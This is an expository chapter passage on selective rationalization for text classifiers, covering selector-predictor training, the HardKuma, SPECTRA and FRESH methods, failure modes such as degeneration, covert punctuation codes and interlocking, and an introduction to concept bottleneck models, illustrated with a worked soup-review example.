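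2. The model draws a mask $z$ from these probabilities. It has one entry per word, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop".
3. The predictor receives the kept words, perhaps "soup was cold", and computes its output.
4. The training procedure measures the prediction error, adds a penalty for long or scattered selections, and adjusts both networks.

The selector learns from the same labelled texts as an ordinary classifier, with no labels marking the right words. It learns which words to choose only from the predictor's errors. In the simplest version, the model draws each word independently. In a second version, each draw depends on the earlier ones, which helps the selector choose whole phrases.

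Lei and colleagues' labels were ratings, so their task loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual rating. With this loss alone, the selector could keep the entire text and leave an ordinary black-box classifier. They therefore add $\lambda_1$ for every selected word and $\lambda_2$ for every switch between keeping and dropping. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use a version that adjusts for the length of the text, $L$, and makes no charge for length until the selected share exceeds a chosen value $d$:

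$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \max\left(0, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_{t} \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of selected words. For "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind", with $d = 0.2$ and both $\lambda$ values set to 1, four possible selections cost the following:

| Selected words | Length term | Switches | Switching term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup was cold | 0.133 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.383 |
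| soup, cold, kind | 0.133 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.758 |
| soup was cold, kind | 0.244 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.619 |
| the whole sentence | 0.800 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

The penalty for selecting three scattered words is almost as large as for the whole sentence, while the penalty for three consecutive words is half as large. The penalty does not depend on what the words mean. Adding "kind" to "soup was cold" raises it by 0.236, so training favours the fuller rationale only if "kind" reduces the prediction loss by more than that. A rationale can therefore omit a word that affects the right answer because including it would raise the penalty too much.

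Lei and colleagues used much smaller values in real training, with $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ set to twice $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, their original penalty for selecting a single ten-word phrase in the middle of a review is 0.0042, about half the mean squared error of their full-text model (0.0087).

The method was tested on beer reviews, in which users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. About 1,000 further reviews have annotations showing which aspect each sentence discusses. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights instead gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% respectively. Ratings predicted from a small share of the words were nearly as accurate as those predicted from the full review.

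These precision figures were impressive in 2016, but the test is lenient. The annotations cover whole sentences, so selecting "the" from a sentence about smell counts as correct. Precision also doesn't measure how much relevant text the selector missed. Lei and colleagues also chose training reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. In the original data the average correlation was 63.5%, so a comment about smell would have been useful evidence about palate.

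### Getting a gradient past a yes-or-no choice

Training adjusts each parameter using the gradient of the loss, but this gradient can't be calculated through a mask of zeros and ones. If the selector's probability for "cold" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, a mask already drawn stays the same, and so does the loss. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but computing it exactly requires running the predictor on every mask. There are 512 masks for the soup sentence and more than $10^{43}$ for a beer review of 145 words, the average length.

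Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It rests on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of drawing mask $z$ for text $x$, and the gradient is with respect to the selector's parameters. The right-hand side requires only the gradient of the selector's probabilities, which are smooth, and the model can approximate the average with a few sampled masks.

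The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose only "cold" is undecided, with a selection probability of 0.5, and the total loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.7 without it. The true gradient with respect to that probability is −0.5, so training should raise it. A sample that includes "cold" gives an estimate of +0.4, and one that omits it gives −1.4. These average to −0.5, but half of the samples lower the probability instead of raising it. With 145 undecided words, the noise is much worse.

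Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid REINFORCE by letting mask values be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the selector outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that determine the shape of a probability distribution called the Kumaraswamy distribution. The model then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

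$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

The middle step stretches the values to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and the last step sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Bastings and colleagues call the result HardKuma. With $a = b = 0.5$, drawing $u = 0.1$ gives a mask value of 0, $u = 0.5$ gives 0.575 and $u = 0.9$ gives 1. At these settings, the word has a 16% chance of being dropped entirely and a 21% chance of being kept at full strength.

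The randomness now comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on the selector, so it is possible to calculate how small changes in $a$ and $b$ would affect a mask value between 0 and 1. The probability that a mask value is exactly zero also has a simple formula. Adding up each word's probability of having a non-zero mask value gives the expected length of the rationale, which training can adjust directly. Developers can therefore set a target length, such as 10% of the text, and the procedure adjusts the weight of the length penalty until the selector meets the target.

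On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached precisions of 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8% while selecting about the same share of words as Lei and colleagues' model. On SST-5 film reviews, it scored 45.8% using around 40% of the text. Lei and colleagues' model scored 42.2%, and a recurrent network given the full text scored 47.4%.

The drawback is that some words may enter the predictor at partial strength. When a word's most likely outcome is a value between 0 and 1, the model uses an average value at test time. "Cold" could then count at 0.6 of its normal strength but still appear in a list of selected words alongside words that count fully.

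### Choosing how much text to keep

Most people would rather read a sentence than a scattering of words, and Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences. Their training objective comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should retain as little as possible about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. In practice, the designer chooses a target share $\pi$, and each sentence with selection probability $\theta$ incurs a penalty of

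$$\theta \ln\frac{\theta}{\pi} + (1-\theta)\ln\frac{1-\theta}{1-\pi}$$

multiplied by a constant $\beta$. This expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector's probability has moved from the target. For $\pi = 0.2$, a sentence with $\theta = 0.2$ costs nothing, one that the selector almost certainly keeps ($\theta = 0.9$) costs 1.15, and one that it almost certainly drops ($\theta = 0.02$) costs 0.15. The selector therefore has to earn every confident choice by improving the prediction.

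Unlike a plain length penalty, this one doesn't keep pushing towards an empty rationale. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was 20% of the sentences. The selector kept 22%, while a model with a length penalty and a threshold kept only 4%. Despite the name "information bottleneck", the penalty doesn't by itself limit how much information gets through. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask that always keeps everything is independent of the text, yet passes all of it on. The rationale is short because $\pi$ is set low.

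During training, the selector uses a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax, in place of each yes-or-no draw. At test time, it keeps the sentences with the highest probabilities, up to the target share. Both the selector and the predictor are BERT models. The table gives their F1 scores, in per cent, on five tasks from the ERASER benchmark. The last two columns give F1 scores for the overlap between the selected words and the words that people marked. This score falls when the selector selects unmarked words or misses marked ones.

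| Dataset | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected, after training with some human rationales | Human rationales only | Overlap | Overlap, after training with some human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| MultiRC (checking answers) | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movies (sentiment) | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
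| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Selecting words first lowered scores by up to seven points in these 2020 results. Giving the selector human rationales for a quarter of the training examples removed most of the loss on FEVER and MultiRC but helped little on the other datasets. Models that read only the human rationales beat the full-text models on every dataset, by as much as 20 points. This suggests that the difficulty is finding the right sentences, not classifying without the others, although people who know the answer may also mark the passages that reveal it. The Evidence Inference articles were too long for BERT, so the selector received extracts chosen beforehand, and only 52% of these contained any of the marked evidence.

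Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the random draws altogether. Their selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and the model finds the mask that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i z_i + r\sum_i z_i z_{i+1} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2$$

with every $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and their sum no greater than a budget $B$. A positive $r$ rewards the selection of neighbouring words. The squared term makes the mask change gradually when the scores change, which gives training an exact gradient.

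Suppose the budget is one word, $r$ is zero, and the scores are 0.9 for "cold", 0.7 for "kind", 0.2 for "soup" and negative for the rest. The best mask gives "cold" 0.6, "kind" 0.4 and every other word exactly 0. If the score of "kind" rises to 0.8, the mask shifts slightly, to 0.55 for "cold" and 0.45 for "kind". At test time, Guerreiro and Martins scale up the scores so that the mask values are close to 0 or 1, and here the model would keep only "cold".

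When limited to 10% to 20% of the words, SPECTRA was about as accurate as the same recurrent network given the full text. It scored 0.80 against 0.83 on film-review sentences (SST) and 0.92 against 0.93 on news topics, and both scored 0.90 on longer film reviews (IMDB). SPECTRA scored higher than the full-text model on hotel reviews, 0.91 against 0.87, but that test set contains only 200 reviews.

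A classifier can work from a much smaller share of the words in a long document than in a single sentence. In one training run with a budget of 2% of the words, SPECTRA still scored 0.89 on IMDB, but its score on SST fell to 0.58. A long review repeats its verdict many times, while a 19-word sentence may state it only once, and 2% of 19 words is less than half a word.

Guerreiro and Martins also compared the rationales with human annotations, using the overlap F1 score. SPECTRA averaged 0.61 on beer reviews and 0.37 on hotel reviews. HardKuma averaged 0.37 and 0.52, but its scores on beer reviews ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In at least one run, the model selected almost nothing. A developer should therefore not expect a single run to match the 98.1% precision that Bastings and colleagues report for the appearance of beers,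 although HardKuma can reach it when training succeeds.

### FRESH: training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues attribute much of this instability to training the selector and the predictor together. Their alternative, FRESH, has three steps. First, they fine-tune an ordinary BERT classifier on the full texts and use it only to score the importance of each word, based on its attention weights or gradients. Next, they keep either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch of text with the highest total score. Finally, they train a new BERT classifier that receives only the shortened texts.

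Selecting words first makes the debate over attention less important. Attention weights may be a poor account of how the first classifier works, but FRESH uses them only to shorten texts. The explanation concerns the new classifier, which has no access to the deleted words, so a bad rule for shortening texts lowers accuracy but doesn't make the rationale less faithful.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with Lei and colleagues' method on five datasets, using BERT models throughout. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes, and each is the best average among the variants tested:

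| Dataset | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AgNews | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movies | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH loses nine points on SST, where it keeps three or four words per sentence, but only one point on the long film reviews. FRESH with attention scores also varied less over five runs on SST, staying between 0.80 and 0.82, while Lei and colleagues' method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. HardKuma performed worst in this comparison, with 0.60 on SST, but Jain and colleagues ran it without tuning its settings. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it and reached 0.80 with a simpler network than BERT.

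Jain and colleagues tested whether people could classify texts from the rationales alone, instead of measuring overlap with human rationales. For each of 100 film reviews, three workers read only the rationale and guessed whether the review was positive. They were right for 92% of the reviews with FRESH's unbroken passages, 88% with Lei and colleagues' passages, and 99% with rationales marked by people. However, they were also right for 84% with randomly chosen passages, because any passage that makes up 30% of a long review contains plenty of opinion. On MultiRC, workers answered 69% correctly with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones. The workers could therefore use the rationales, but these results are only modest evidence that FRESH had found the decisive words.

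The workers found unbroken passages easier to read than scattered words, especially on MultiRC, where they rated the passages 3.7 out of 5 and the scattered words 2.5. But the classifier often scored slightly higher with scattered words, so choosing passages can trade some accuracy for readability, much as the switching penalty does in joint training.

### What the predictor cannot have used

If $g$ is the selector and $f$ the predictor, a rationale model computes

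$$z = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(z \odot x)$$

where $z \odot x$ is the text with the unselected words removed or blanked out. Once the mask is fixed, replacing an unselected word with any other word leaves the prediction exactly the same. This is true however large or opaque $f$ is, and it needs no experiment to confirm it. Feeding the rationale directly to the predictor also reproduces the prediction exactly, so sufficiency holds by construction.

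Post-hoc methods can produce similar-looking extracts without this guarantee. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, take a trained classifier and search for a mask that keeps the class score high for the retained text and low for the rest. They report state-of-the-art results on a task of extracting whole paragraphs, without training a specialised model. But the classifier made its original prediction from the full text, and the mask shows how the classifier behaves on altered versions of that text.

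The guarantee is only that unselected words don't affect the predictor once the selection is made. The selector reads the whole text, so a word outside the explanation can still change the label, as in SENN. For example, if "soup" becomes "beer", the selector may choose "kind" instead of "cold".

The predictor can also receive more information than the selected words. HardKuma multiplies the vectors of dropped words by zero but keeps their places in the sequence, so the predictor still has access to the positions of the gaps and the length of the text. On tasks that pair a document with a question or claim, such as MultiRC, Jain and colleagues and Paranjape and colleagues give the predictor the full question or claim and select only from the document. A prediction could then depend mostly on the wording of the question, even though a passage from the document is shown as the rationale.

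Classifying only from the selected words doesn't guarantee that the selection includes all the relevant evidence. A review may complain about the soup in four places, but a length penalty discourages the selector from keeping more than one of them. A long rationale also explains less than a highlighted phrase would suggest, because the reader knows only that the classifier used some of its words. Thirty per cent of an average review in the Movies dataset is more than 200 words.

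The rationale shows which text the predictor received, but not how the predictor used it. One of Paranjape and colleagues' models had to check the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" against an encyclopedia article. It selected evidence about forced labour and wrongly classified the claim as supported. Paranjape and colleagues reasonably guess that the predictor treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same, but the rationale can't confirm this because the model doesn't show how much each word contributed or what rule combined them.

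The choice of words is just as opaque. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't readily explain why the model selected a particular rationale. With joint training, the reason lies in the selector's parameters, and the selector may even learn to pick words that encode the label for the classifier without being evidence for that label. FRESH's selections can be traced to the words with the highest attention weights or gradients in the first classifier. But those scores may not reflect how that classifier judged the text, a doubt that Jain and Wallace raised about attention.

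## How jointly trained word selection goes wrong

Joint training rewards a selector when the predictor outputs the right label from the selected words, whether or not those words are evidence for the label. The loss falls just as much if the two networks learn to communicate the label in some other way.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose half of the restaurant reviews in a training set are positive, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. Neither mark is informative about the label. The selector reads the whole review and classifies it correctly 90% of the time. It keeps a single comma if it classifies the review as positive, a single full stop if negative, and drops everything else. As a result, 90% of the commas that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this and classifies reviews with 90% accuracy from one punctuation mark.

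This code can achieve a lower training loss than a selection of words that are real evidence for the label. If the code lets the predictor be right 90% of the time, and the predictor assigns its answers a probability of 0.9, the average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) is 0.33. If phrases such as "soup was cold" allow only 85% accuracy, the loss at a matching probability of 0.85 is 0.42, and three words also incur a larger length penalty than one mark.

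For "The soup was cold, but the waiter was kind.", the model would output "negative" with a full stop as its rationale. The rationale is still sufficient by construction, but the selector did the classifying, and the rationale doesn't show how.

Such a code can start by chance. An untrained selector might happen to keep the comma in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. The predictor then becomes slightly more likely to predict "positive" when it receives a comma. The selector can now lower the loss by keeping commas more often in positive reviews, which strengthens the predictor's association between commas and positive reviews.

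### Degeneration and the complement predictor

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use the term degeneration for a failure in which the rationale encodes the label in trivial information, such as punctuation or position. They found signs of it in Lei and colleagues' method. On passages about the appearance of beers, the selector tended to pick colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the networks may have learned to use half of the colour words to signal a positive label and the other half to signal a negative one. The evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may really prefer some colours.

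Their repair adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss, $L_c$ the complement predictor's loss and $h$ a chosen margin, the selector pays an extra penalty of

$$\max(0,\; L_p - L_c + h)$$

Let $h$ be 0.2. Under the punctuation code, the complement predictor receives almost the whole review, so its loss is also about 0.33 and the penalty is 0.2. If the selector keeps the real evidence instead, the predictor's loss is 0.42 and the complement predictor's might be 0.65, close to the 0.69 of guessing, so the penalty is zero. The total loss is now 0.53 with the code and 0.42 with the real evidence, so training favors selecting the real evidence.

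Yu, Chang and colleagues also built an "introspective" selector, which first labels the full text with an ordinary classifier and then chooses words with that label in hand. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes coding easier. They tested it on the beer passages and on a task of naming the relation between two entities in a sentence, with rationales averaging eight and six words. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, from the rationale and from the remaining words:

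| Selection | Beer: rationale | Beer: remaining words | Relations: rationale | Relations: remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective selector | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

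On the beer passages, eight words chosen by the introspective selector predicted the label as accurately as the full text. The discarded words predicted it almost as accurately, so most of the evidence was evidently outside the rationale. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy from the discarded words to 73.6%, still far above the 51.3% reached when no words are left, and lowered accuracy from the selected words by 1.7 points. Two human evaluators who saw only the discarded words reported having too little information for 54.0% of texts, compared with 43.5% for Lei and colleagues' method.

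The complement predictor constrains only the text left out of the rationale. A selector could therefore keep "soup was cold" together with a full stop, and the predictor that reads the rationale could still rely on the full stop.

### A label hidden in the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a wider range of codes, which they call Trojan explanations. The position or length of the selection can encode the label. The absence of a signal can also encode it, if the predictor outputs one class whenever the selected words suggest none of the others.

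To test for such codes, they trained a separate classifier to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask, without the words. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 69.1% on IMDB and 59.7% on SST-2 for Lei and colleagues' method, and 62.8% on SST-2 for HardKuma. For FRESH, which trains its two parts separately, it reached 54.2% on IMDB and 52.2% on SST-2. Another classifier received only the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On IMDB, it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% when given the same information about the full text.

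Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictor uses the signal. A selector that isn't encoding the label could leave similar traces if, for example, complaints tend to be longer than praise. The lower figures for FRESH on these two datasets fit the idea that joint training allows such codes to develop, although FRESH's masks were more revealing than Lei and colleagues' on the clinical-trial dataset.

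A rationale can also be misleading when the selector and predictor share no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could reach its decision because of "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which is likely to lead the predictor to the same label. The rationale would look sensible but have nothing to do with how the selector decided.

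Their remedy is to reverse the order, so that a classifier labels the full text first and a selector then looks for words that support the decision. Accuracy can't fall, because the label still comes from the full text, but there is no longer a guarantee that unselected words played no part. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, keep the original order and inject noise into the rationales during training, which should make a code less reliable. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, compared noise injection with Lei and colleagues' method on three aspects of beer reviews at three rationale lengths. It improved the overlap with human-marked words in four of the nine settings and reduced it in five.

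### Interlocking

Joint training can also settle on a rationale that works poorly for both networks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The predictor trains only on the words it receives, so it fits the selector's early, poor choices. When the selector picks a better word, the predictor does badly because it hasn't been trained on that word, and the selector goes back to the poor one.

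Suppose the selector can keep either "soup" or "was cold", and the predictor has adapted to one or the other. The losses, invented for this example, are:

| | Selector keeps "soup" | Selector keeps "was cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor adapted to "soup" | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Predictor adapted to "was cold" | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If training starts in the top left, neither network can lower the loss by changing alone, although changing together would lower it. Gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector keeps "was cold" with probability $p$, and the predictor always switches to whichever version suits that mixture better, the average loss is the smaller of $0.60 + 0.15p$ and $0.80 - 0.50p$. It rises from 0.60 to about 0.65 at $p = 0.31$ before falling to 0.30 at $p = 1$. Gradient descent follows decreasing loss, so it won't get past this rise. The loss is concave in the selector's choices,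 which puts the stable points at the extremes.

A2R, a fix proposed by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, adds a second predictor that takes in every word, weighted by the selector's probability for that word. The main predictor's mask is still drawn from the same probabilities. Because "cold" always has some weight in the second predictor's input, training through that predictor can raise the word's probability before the main predictor has learned to use it. Training also pushes the two predictors toward similar outputs.

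In two later comparisons of BERT-based models on beer reviews, A2R's selections matched human-marked words better than those of Lei and colleagues' method. A2R's overlap F1 was five to nine points higher, depending on the aspect, in Yuan, Hu and colleagues' *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), and two to six points higher in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and requires choosing how much weight to give the second predictor.

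Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, train the selector and predictor separately. They replace gradient descent on the selector with a genetic search, which tries many variants and builds on the best. Such a search can get past worse solutions to reach a better one. They report better results than several competing methods on one synthetic and one real-world benchmark.

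### Shortcuts in the data, and correlations that selection creates

Some misleading words do predict the label in the training data. People who like the smell of a beer usually like its appearance too, so a classifier can use a phrase about smell to predict the appearance rating. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on appearance labels and found that it also predicted the aroma and palate ratings well. This shows how closely the aspects are connected, although a classifier that only recognised general enthusiasm would give the same result.

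The complement predictor can make shortcuts worse because it pushes the selector to include every word that predicts the label. For a sentence about working at a software company to pay off college loans, Yu, Chang and colleagues' full model selected "loans" as well as the company, although the loans were irrelevant to the relation it had to name. The INVRAT method instead looks for rationales that predict the label in the same way across several subsets of the data, because a shortcut may hold in only some of them. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, its overlap was 11.5 points higher than that of Lei and colleagues' method for appearance, but only one or two points higher for aroma and palate.

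Cleaning the data wouldn't stop the punctuation code, because the selector creates the correlation. Liu and colleagues describe the problem using probabilities, where $Y$ is the label, $T$ is a trivial pattern and $g$ is the selector. In the dataset, $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$, so the pattern is uninformative. But the predictor learns from selected examples, where $P(Y \mid T, g)$ can be quite different. In the example above, the probability that a review is positive given a comma is 0.5 in the dataset, but 0.9 when the selector has picked the comma.

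They first noticed the problem when they trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random words reached about 95% accuracy on beer aroma. A predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. The 95% accuracy didn't carry over to validation data, which suggests that the first predictor had largely memorised its training texts. The experiment shows that a powerful predictor can fit meaningless selections, but not that the selector and predictor had developed a working code.

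A second test trains an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a comma from a negative review. The attacker succeeded at a very high rate against Lei and colleagues' model.

The repair trains the predictor to output equal probabilities for whatever the attacker selects. The attacker may also pick real evidence, such as "waiter was kind" from the soup review, and the predictor shouldn't unlearn that. Suppose phrases of this kind occur in 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. The selector picks them from the positive reviews, with a target of 1, and the attacker from the negative reviews, with a target of 0.5. The predictor's best output is

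$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.875$$

The same calculation gives 0.75 for a comma, which occurs in every review. So the repair still allows the code, but it makes selecting real evidence more rewarding.

With the repair, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%. Overlap with human-marked words rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer settings, and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service. Liu and colleagues used a single random starting point for all their text experiments. This weakens the evidence for the smaller gains, because HardKuma's results varied a lot from run to run in Guerreiro and Martins's tests.

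### Why pretrained transformers choose worse words

Yuan and colleagues report that a stronger network can find worse rationales. On beer aroma, Lei and colleagues' method had an overlap F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. Three other methods also did worse with BERT than with either recurrent network.

Yuan and colleagues blame what they call token homogeneity. By BERT's last layer, the words' vectors have mixed so thoroughly that a selector can hardly distinguish "cold" from "the". They measure this by adding up the variance of each vector entry across the words of a sentence, and the total is much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones. The total would also fall if all the entries shrank, but the words' attention patterns converge in the last layers too.

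Poor selection matters more when a strong predictor can get the right answer anyway. Yuan and colleagues counted test reviews that BERT classified correctly even though the rationale covered at most 20% of the human-marked words and consisted largely of punctuation, articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. This was true of 47.7% of reviews when "largely" meant 30% of the rationale, and of 12.4% when it meant 50%. The 50% threshold is more convincing because ordinary English phrases contain many such words.

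Their method, PLMR, divides one BERT model between the two tasks. The first seven of its twelve layers select, while the words' vectors are still distinct, and the other five predict. The last two selecting layers discard words in stages, so irrelevant words stop mixing with the rest. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and an extra loss term compares its two results to stop it from adapting to a bad rationale. The overlap F1 scores, with about 10% of each review selected, are:

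| BERT-based method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new selector. However, PLMR may lose the guarantee that discarded words can't affect the predictor. Yuan and colleagues write the predictor's input as the selected words, but BERT's later layers normally work on vectors from the earlier ones. If PLMR's predictor receives those vectors, it also receives information about the discarded words.

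### Learning rationales from a teacher

Joint training is especially hard for small networks because the selector and predictor each need the other to be competent in order to learn. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, avoid this problem by first training a large rationale model, the teacher. A smaller student then learns from its own prediction errors and from the teacher's choices. For every word, the loss measures how far the student's selection probability is from the teacher's. Ignoring sampling noise, if the teacher keeps "cold" with probability 0.9 and the student with 0.4, that word adds 0.55 to the loss. A similar term compares their label probabilities. Training starts with softened probabilities, which show the teacher's general preferences, and gradually sharpens them into yes-or-no choices.

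On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Full text | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

The students also beat versions of themselves that read the full text, but those versions had no teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that reading less text helps. The teacher's rationales seem to matter more than its label probabilities. In an ablation on images, a small student reached 88.9% without a teacher, 96.7% when it copied only the teacher's rationales, and 70.2% when it copied only the label probabilities.

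Dai and Goebel judge rationales by accuracy at a given length, not by overlap with human annotations. They acknowledge that select-then-predict models can still learn covert codes, but argue that a student trained to follow a teacher has less freedom to invent one. This helps only if the teacher's rationales are sound. If the teacher signals the label by selecting commas or full stops, a student that copies it will learn the same code, and its accuracy will still be high. Liu and colleagues reject accuracy as the main measure for this reason.

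### When someone adds text to a review

Irrelevant text can mislead even a model that ignores most of its input. Suppose someone appends "The bakery next door was lovely." to the soup review. The addition does little harm if the selector still keeps only "soup was cold". But the selector may choose "lovely" instead or as well, especially if it can keep a fixed share of the text, because a longer text then lets it keep more words. If the selector uses a punctuation code, "lovely" could change its hidden judgement, and the only visible change would be that it selects a comma instead of a full stop.

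Reviews sometimes contain such distractions naturally. In one of Dai and Goebel's examples, an IMDB review criticises a television adaptation of the film. This criticism misled the small model without a teacher into choosing the wrong label, while the distilled version followed the teacher's selection and got it right. A single example can't establish robustness. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, to support the view that training on rationales may make a predictor more robust. But they also use an attacker to show that a predictor can be easy to fool with words already in the review. Yuan and colleagues leave PLMR's resistance to attacks for future work.

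### Sufficient words and acceptable reasons

Dai and Goebel argue that a rationale doesn't have to be a reason that people would accept. If a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, the name is a useful rationale even though it is a poor medical reason, because a reader who sees it knows not to trust the prediction. This is a good defence of showing a model's shortcuts, because the reader can recognise the hospital's name and see what is wrong with relying on it.

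A full stop is just as sufficient for the prediction "negative", and the predictor relies on it just as completely. But the reader can't tell from it what in the review led the selector to keep a full stop instead of a comma. Jacovi and Goldberg note that developers use rationales to find out whether a model used the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and that people may want to dispute a decision by pointing to words the model ignored. When the selected words are a code, they support neither use, even though they are sufficient by construction. A restaurant owner who objects that the model ignored "the waiter was kind" can't tell from the full stop whether the selector had already taken that phrase into account.

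## Putting named concepts between the text and the label

The restaurant owner could check whether the kind waiter counted if the classifier had to score the service before producing a label. Each such score measures a concept, which is a property of a text that a person can name and check, such as "complains about the food". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from them alone. The layer of concept scores is called the bottleneck because all information for the label must pass through it.

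### Two scores for the soup review

The model has two parts. The concept encoder $g$ turns the text $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the readout $f$ turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Let the concepts be food and service, each scored −1 for criticism, 0 for no opinion and +1 for praise. For "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind", the encoder outputs −1 for food and +1 for service. The readout is a weighted sum with invented weights of 0.9 for food and 0.6 for service, and a bias of 0.1:

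$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (+1) = -0.2, \qquad P(\text{positive}) \approx 0.45$$

The label is "negative", by the same narrow margin as in the bag-of-words model, but the contributions now come from the concepts food and service instead of the words "cold" and "kind". The owner can see that the waiter's service raised the score by 0.6 and that the food lowered it by more.

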